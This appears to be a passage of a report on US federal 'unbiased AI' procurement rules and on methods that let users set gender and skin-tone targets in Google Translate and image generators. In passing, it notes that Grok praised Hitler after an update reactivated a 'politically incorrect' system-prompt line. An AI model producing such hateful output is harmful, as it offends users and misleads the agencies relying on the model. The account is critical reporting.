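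The example fits the order's binding rules poorly, because those rules cover models that generate natural language and let agencies decide whether to apply them to image models. The other two examples, a refusal to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements and an answer about misgendering, also concern left-wing bias. The order doesn't mention Grok's recent praise of Hitler.

The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI. Read literally, that could cover a developer who trains an image model to draw more female doctors, but not one who leaves it drawing mostly men. On that reading, the order treats the untouched default as neutral, although the default inherits the skew in the training data. The order makes an exception for judgments that users can readily see, which might protect a developer who published the instruction given to the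 model.

### What vendors have to disclose

The order told the White House budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. It also told the office to avoid demanding model weights where practical. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, presents the ban as a set of transparency duties.

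The Office of Management and Budget issued the guidance on 11 December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". For every language model, agencies must request an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources for users; and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

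System prompts belong to a second tier of information, which an agency may request if it thinks the planned use calls for it. The tier also includes content filters, changes made to comply with foreign regulations, changes by resellers, and the results of bias tests. As an example of such a test, the guidance gives paired prompts on political topics. Anthropic had released its version a month earlier. Where practicable, agencies buying image generators should use the guidance to decide what documents to request.

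Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the model. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

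### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The order remains in force, but agencies apply it differently. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, added a contract clause in May. It calls for independent testing, including paired prompts and checks for drift over time, which partly answers Hickok's first criticism. For now, it exempts contracts for managing and operating the department's facilities.

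By contrast, the June draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, required compliance with the "unbiased AI principles" and banned built-in partisan judgments. Contractors objected that they often resell models they don't control. One industry coalition wrote that such companies cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

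The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, mostly drops the term. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. This softens the first principle. The second remains mainly as the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend them at any time. A formal rule, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

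A day after the GSA clause took effect, the Pentagon told its purchasing officials that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory. Its memo includes template contract language that officials can adapt to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Can a government ask for neutrality?

The government has a good case for setting some conditions. Any large customer specifies what it wants, and an agency that answers questions from the whole public has better reason than most to avoid a tool that favours one party. The order also leaves the private market alone, at least formally, so companies can keep selling other models to everyone else. The budget office recognises in its guidance that an agency can add its own system instructions to a vendor's, so a developer could adjust the federal version of a model without changing the public one,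 though it may find a single version cheaper.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as neutral. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias, and the order itself is not neutral. It calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among its concepts. Researchers study both, and a user may want a factual answer about the evidence for either. A model could give equal space to both sides, follow the weight of evidence or reflect public opinion, but these targets conflict. For example, giving equal space to both sides on whether human activity is warming the climate would misrepresent the science and so violate the order's own requirement that models be truthful.

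Paired prompts avoid part of this difficulty because testers compare how a model treats each side and don't have to decide who is right. The comparison can reveal, for example, that a model writes jokes about only one party's leaders. But someone still has to choose the topics and decide which questions have two reasonable sides, and a government could make those choices to suit itself. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the GSA's shorter clause leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did, but still some.

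Disclosure is easier to enforce because an agency can check whether it has received a document without deciding what neutrality means. It also suits a divided public, because people can read the same instruction even if they disagree about it. Grok's published prompt let reporters find the "politically incorrect" line within days. But the lines xAI later blamed came from old code that an update had reactivated, so the published text didn't guarantee what instructions Grok was receiving. A system prompt also doesn't reveal what a developer has trained into a model. Anthropic, for example, rewards Claude in training for traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. It has published several of these traits, but users couldn't have found them in the system prompt.

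The federal disclosures go to the agency that buys the model, and the budget office's guidance doesn't require the agency to publish them. They can also arrive late, since the GSA clause gives contractors seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, and xAI's faulty update in July lasted 16 hours. To catch a change like that in time, an agency would have to run its own paired prompts every few hours, which the clause allows.

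## Visible choices: Google Translate and user-set targets

Federal disclosure rules give information to the agency that buys a model, but no choice to the person typing a request. Google Translate does offer a choice in one narrow case. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it", so "O bir doktor" can mean "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor". For years Google Translate picked one, and it tended to make doctors male and nurses female because it learned from hundreds of millions of existing translations on the web (Kuczmarski, 2018, *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*).

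In December 2018, Google Translate started to show both feminine and masculine translations of Turkish phrases and sentences into English. It did the same for single English words, such as "surgeon", translated into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish.

### One Turkish sentence through two designs

*Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) describes the first design. When a user typed "O bir doktor", a classifier first predicted whether the sentence left the person's sex open. A list of pronouns wouldn't have been enough, because Turkish often drops the pronoun, as in "Biliyor mu?", which can mean "Does he know?" or "Does she know?". If the classifier labelled the sentence as open, the system requested a feminine translation, a masculine one and one with no sex specified. A marker at the start of the sentence specified which version the translation model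 should produce.

The last step compared the two translations and showed both only if they differed in gender alone. "She is a doctor" and "He is a doctor" differ only in the pronoun, so the user saw both. In longer sentences, the model might also write "really" in one version and "actually" in the other, in which case the system discarded the pair and showed the single default translation. This rule kept unrelated differences out of the pairs, but the system found only about 60% of the sentences that should have had two versions.

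The second design, which Johnson (2020) describes in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, translates the sentence first and then rewrites it if needed. It might translate the Turkish "O bir doktor" as "He is a doctor". When the system detects that the English specifies a sex and the Turkish doesn't, a second, small model rewrites the sentence as "She is a doctor". The system then checks that nothing else has changed. Because the second version starts from the first, stray differences, such as "really" in one and "actually" in the other, are much less likely.

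Google trained the rewriter on millions of English sentences in which a program had swapped the pronouns. Because "her" can become either "him" or "his", Google used a language model to select the more natural result. Translation from Turkish no longer needed its own classifier, and Google added Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. It also began to offer both versions of sentences translated from English into Spanish.

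Google measured the gain as "bias reduction", the relative fall in how often the system chooses a sex that the original doesn't specify. For Turkish it rose from 60% with the first design to 95% with the second. Johnson had estimated in 2018 that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous. If the original system guessed in all of those, the first design still guessed in about one Turkish query in 25, and the second in about one in 200. When the new system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time. In the other 3%, the extra version could be nonsense, as a masculine version of "O benim annem" ("She is my mother") would be. Google didn't describe the sentences it tested, so these rates may not hold for harder text.

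### What Translate does now

Google's help page still describes the feature. Without switching anything on, users can get feminine and masculine translations of single words in several languages, and of short phrases and sentences in fewer. A message above the results identifies the translations as gender-specific. The two versions appear in alphabetical order by label, so in English the feminine one comes first, regardless of which is more common. The page doesn't list the languages, so it doesn't confirm that Turkish sentences still get both versions.

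Google has since added a more open-ended choice. In *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*, Sheets (2026) announced alternatives for idioms and colloquial phrases, with an "understand" button that explains them and an "ask" button for questions about the user's own situation. The feature launched first in the US and India. The announcement doesn't mention gender, though a user could presumably ask about it.

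The older feature was built for simple sentences, and Translate does much worse when a sentence mentions two people. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested it on six languages without gendered pronouns. In one Indonesian example, Isabella loves sports, Ali loves music, and "dia" wants to be a professional athlete. The context points to Isabella, so the translation should use "she". Google Translate used the right pronoun in 55% of such sentences. In sentences about leadership and professional success, Google Translate and GPT-4 used male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones.

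Google Translate's overall score of 22% is less informative. Where the context gave no clue to gender, the test accepted only a neutral pronoun, as in "One is helpful and kind", which few English speakers would write. A pair of translations would serve most readers better, but the scoring allowed only one correct pronoun.

### From two readings to millions

Even within translation, the number of alternatives doubles with each person whose gender is ambiguous. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The secretary was angry with the boss", which has four Spanish translations because Spanish needs a grammatical gender for both people. Earlier systems offered only two, with everyone masculine or everyone feminine, so a user couldn't get a translation with a female secretary and a male boss.

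Garg and his colleagues at Apple instead produce one sentence with a choice for each person. The user picks "el secretario" or "la secretaria", and "el jefe" or "la jefa". The system also records that the word for "angry" describes the secretary, so "enojado" changes to "enojada" when the user picks "la secretaria". This one sentence replaces four separate translations, and a sentence with ten such choices would replace 1,024.

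Asking a chatbot for every version is less reliable. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test in which ChatGPT was asked for all the gendered Italian translations of 50 English sentences. It got 16 entirely right. For half of the sentences it left out valid versions, and every missing version contained a feminine form, so the lists still favoured the masculine default.

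A prompt for a picture leaves far more details unspecified than a sentence to be translated does. Two sexes, three age groups and six skin tones make 36 versions of "a doctor". Three kinds of clothing, three rooms and three times of day bring the total to 972. Twenty-four attributes with two values each would give nearly 17 million. A separate control for each attribute, as in Apple's design, would reduce this to 24 choices, but few people want to make that many before they see a picture.

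Translation and image generation also differ in what the user needs. Someone translating a Turkish message often knows who "o" refers to, or can find out, and can pick the correct version from the two offered. An invented doctor has no true sex, and a skewed default shows only over many pictures, so it makes more sense to let the user choose the proportions.

### Fair Diffusion: a weighted coin for each picture

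Fair Diffusion, first released in 2023, lets users set targets for image models such as Stable Diffusion without retraining them. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, describe how a user fills in a table of prompts and target proportions. If "firefighter" has a target of 50% women, each picture has an equal chance of being steered toward "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. For a 70/30 split, the user changes those chances to 70% and 30%.

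The steering adds a term to ordinary guidance. At each step, Fair Diffusion uses

*ε̂* = *ε*(*z*) + *s*[*ε*(*z*, *p*) − *ε*(*z*)] + *γ*

where *ε* is the model's noise prediction, *z* is the unfinished picture, *p* is the prompt, *s* is the strength of ordinary guidance and *γ* is the extra push toward one sex and away from the other. With the same starting noise, the overall composition stays much the same while the person changes.

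The researchers made 250 pictures for each of about 150 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They grouped the occupations by whether they skewed female or male in the training data. In both groups, the median share of women ended up between 46% and 54%. Some occupations still missed that range. "Dishwasher" was especially difficult, apparently because the word also means a machine. The method also brought three age groups close to a third each.

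The result depended on how the researchers worded the steering. None of the four other wordings they tried, including "female gender" and one that mentioned "non-binary person", brought both groups of occupations into range. Stable Diffusion seemed to have learned little about what "non-binary" means. A user can set any proportion in the table, but the model must be able to draw what the words describe.

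### Declaring a target and auditing the result

Nizam and Davis work only with the text of the prompt, so their method also suits closed models. The user sets a target share for each group, and a language model writes a prompt for each one, such as "a doctor who is Asian". If the user wants *N* pictures and group *i* has a target share of *qᵢ*, the system uses that group's prompt for about *qᵢN* of them.

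The experiment used 36 prompts. Thirty named jobs of high, moderate or low status, and six described people in other ways, such as "someone smiling" and "a person suspected of a crime". For each prompt, the researchers generated 50 ordinary pictures and 50 for each target they tested. When the target was equal shares, the most common light skin type in pictures of high-status jobs fell from 69% to 27%, and the two darkest types together rose from under 2% to 30%.

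The table compares the method with three others on the same version of Stable Diffusion. The error is the sum of squared gaps from equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin, so lower is better. EntiGen adds fixed phrases to the prompt, and ITI-GEN learns what to add from reference pictures.

| Status of job | No change | EntiGen | ITI-GEN | Fair Diffusion | Quota of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
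| High | 0.179 | 0.305 | 0.344 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Moderate | 0.122 | 0.294 | 0.274 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| Low | 0.087 | 0.535 | 0.388 | 0.170 | 0.039 |

EntiGen and ITI-GEN left the mix of skin tones less even than it was without them. With EntiGen, 93% of the people in low-status jobs had dark skin. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so words for dark skin strongly affect the images, while words for light skin have hardly any effect. Fair Diffusion did best on moderate-status jobs but overshot on low-status ones, where the model already tended to draw people with darker skin.

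The exact sizes of these gains are doubtful. By the paper's own formula, the published skin tones for high-status jobs imply a starting error of at least 0.22, not 0.179. The quota method also reduced the average error on three other models by 69% to 91%, but several of the percentages given for DALL·E 2 don't match the errors listed beside them. The skin tones themselves changed enough that these inconsistencies don't cast doubt on the change.

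A more basic problem is that the declared targets for jobs are shares of racial groups, because employment statistics use such labels, while the audit counts skin tones. Nizam and Davis chose to count skin tones because nobody can reliably read race from a face, but a low error therefore doesn't confirm the racial mix the user asked for. The target and the audit use the same categories only for the six prompts that don't name a job. For the two about crime, whose original pictures skewed toward dark skin, each of the six skin types ended up within about two percentage points of its 16.7% target.

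As a deliberately extreme target, the researchers asked for 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% White and 5% Asian people in high-status jobs. Of 50 pictures, 43 showed the darkest of the six skin types and none showed the next two. The system moved strongly in the requested direction but lost much of the wide variety in skin tone among people who would be called Black or Indian, a loss the mismatch can hide. The study didn't test whether naming a race changes a person's clothes or surroundings, as naming a country often does.

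Quotas can also exclude groups with low targets when batches are small, a problem that did not show up in the experiment's batches of 50. The system's target for doctors, for example, was 55.2% White and 5.8% Black. In a batch of four, rounding always gives two White doctors, one Asian, one other and no Black doctor. Random draws, as in Fair Diffusion, would include at least one Black doctor in about 21% of such batches. For a single picture, the quota always produces a White doctor. A chat product that makes one image at a time would therefore have to draw at random or keep a tally across requests.

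In *DebiasPI*, Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a tally to remove a group from DALL·E 3's options once that group had reached its quota. They imagined the user as a newsroom editor illustrating success stories. Without any instruction, DALL·E 3 drew men for 197 of 200 headlines. With the tally, a request for 90% women produced exactly 45 in 50 pictures. A request for 90% White people produced only 40, although the paper describes this target as met exactly. Meeting it would have left five pictures for the eight other groups, and the system gave each group at least one. No instruction got DALL·E 3 to produce the four palest shades on the Monk skin tone scale. Comparing the results with the target at least reveals such failures.

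### FairT2I: finding the gaps automatically

All these systems need somebody to decide which attributes to control. *FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) gives that job to a language model, which reads the prompt and lists the attributes that the image model is likely to fill in by default, with possible values for each. The system picks values at random and adds them to the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary". It also works on prompts without people, such as one for a small house on a mountain top.

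Twenty people rated sets of nine Stable Diffusion 3.5 images from 1 to 5. For job prompts, the variety rating rose from 2.79 to 3.92 when GPT-4o made the lists. Image quality hardly changed, but the rating for matching the prompt fell from 4.08 to 3.79. On a broader set of prompts, variety rose less, from 2.76 to 3.44.

The outcome depends heavily on the list. When another language model, DeepSeek-V3, made the lists, the five most common labels for pictures of nurses were all of women, and "multiracial woman" accounted for 49%. Sakurai and Sato call this overcorrection. It looks more like a gap the detector missed, because DeepSeek listed only one sex for 35 of the 131 jobs, so sex could not vary for those jobs. GPT-4o listed male, female and non-binary for 109 of the jobs. Choosing among these with equal odds would make a third of the people non-binary, a target hardly anyone would knowingly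 choose. The user should therefore see the list before the system uses it.

### Who would open the menu?

A control that few people use won't change a model's overall output much. Suppose a model draws 80% men by default and 5% of its users set the share to 50%. If everyone makes the same number of pictures, the overall share falls only to 78.5%. OpenAI's figure of 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day is weak evidence of how many would set a proportion, because picking an old model is a different act. The experiments with Fair Diffusion, DebiasPI and the quota system used targets that researchers had chosen, so their results don't show how many users would set their own. Nizam and Davis leave how users would set targets to future work.

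Google Translate largely avoids this problem because users see both versions without opening a settings page, whereas they have to open one to change ChatGPT's personality preset. An image product could similarly show a varied first set of pictures, with a line underneath where users can see what was varied and change it. The developer would still have to choose a good default for people who ignored the line.

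Users also can't adjust defaults they don't know about. Someone who asks for a car is unlikely to wonder whose taste the result reflects. Automatic detection helps if the product shows users what it found. Even a short, imperfect list is more useful than an empty box that leaves users to guess the model's tendencies, and users who notice a missing entry can add it.

If few women are chief executives partly because of discrimination, a target that matches job statistics reproduces the effects of that discrimination in the pictures. Sakurai and Sato acknowledge that real-world proportions aren't inherently fair, and their method includes a setting, *T*, to adjust them. If *q* is a group's share in the statistics, the system draws that group with a probability proportional to *q*^(1/*T*). At *T* = 1 the pictures match the statistics, and as *T* grows they approach equal shares. For a job with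 10% women, *T* = 2 gives 25% women and *T* = 4 gives about 37%.

For "a person suspected of a crime", Nizam and Davis use equal shares of skin tones instead of arrest records, because those records partly reflect how the police work. But unequal access to education and jobs similarly shapes employment figures, so it isn't obvious why those are acceptable when arrest records aren't. The best defence of their system is that it records the target and its source, which gives critics something definite to dispute. A user may also have a good reason to depart from both reality and equality. Friedrich and colleagues mention advertisements that deliberately over-represent a group to draw attention to discrimination.

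Both papers recognise that the same freedom lets a user exclude a group entirely. This adds little to what people can already do, since anyone can type "a white doctor" repeatedly. The exclusion would matter more if an employer or a school set the target for everyone who uses its account without telling them.

Local targets raise a question of privacy as well as fairness. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that Fair Diffusion could follow the job statistics of the country where the user lives. Inferring that country from a network address means guessing whom the user wants to see. A Turkish speaker in Berlin who asks for "a happy family" may not want the most common kind of family in Germany, and a traveller would get different pictures of doctors in different countries. It is reasonable to argue that local statistics imply nothing about the user when the picture shows a hospital ward, but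 much less so when it is for a birthday card. In Nizam and Davis's system, the user names the place, which takes one extra question and makes the assumption easy to correct.
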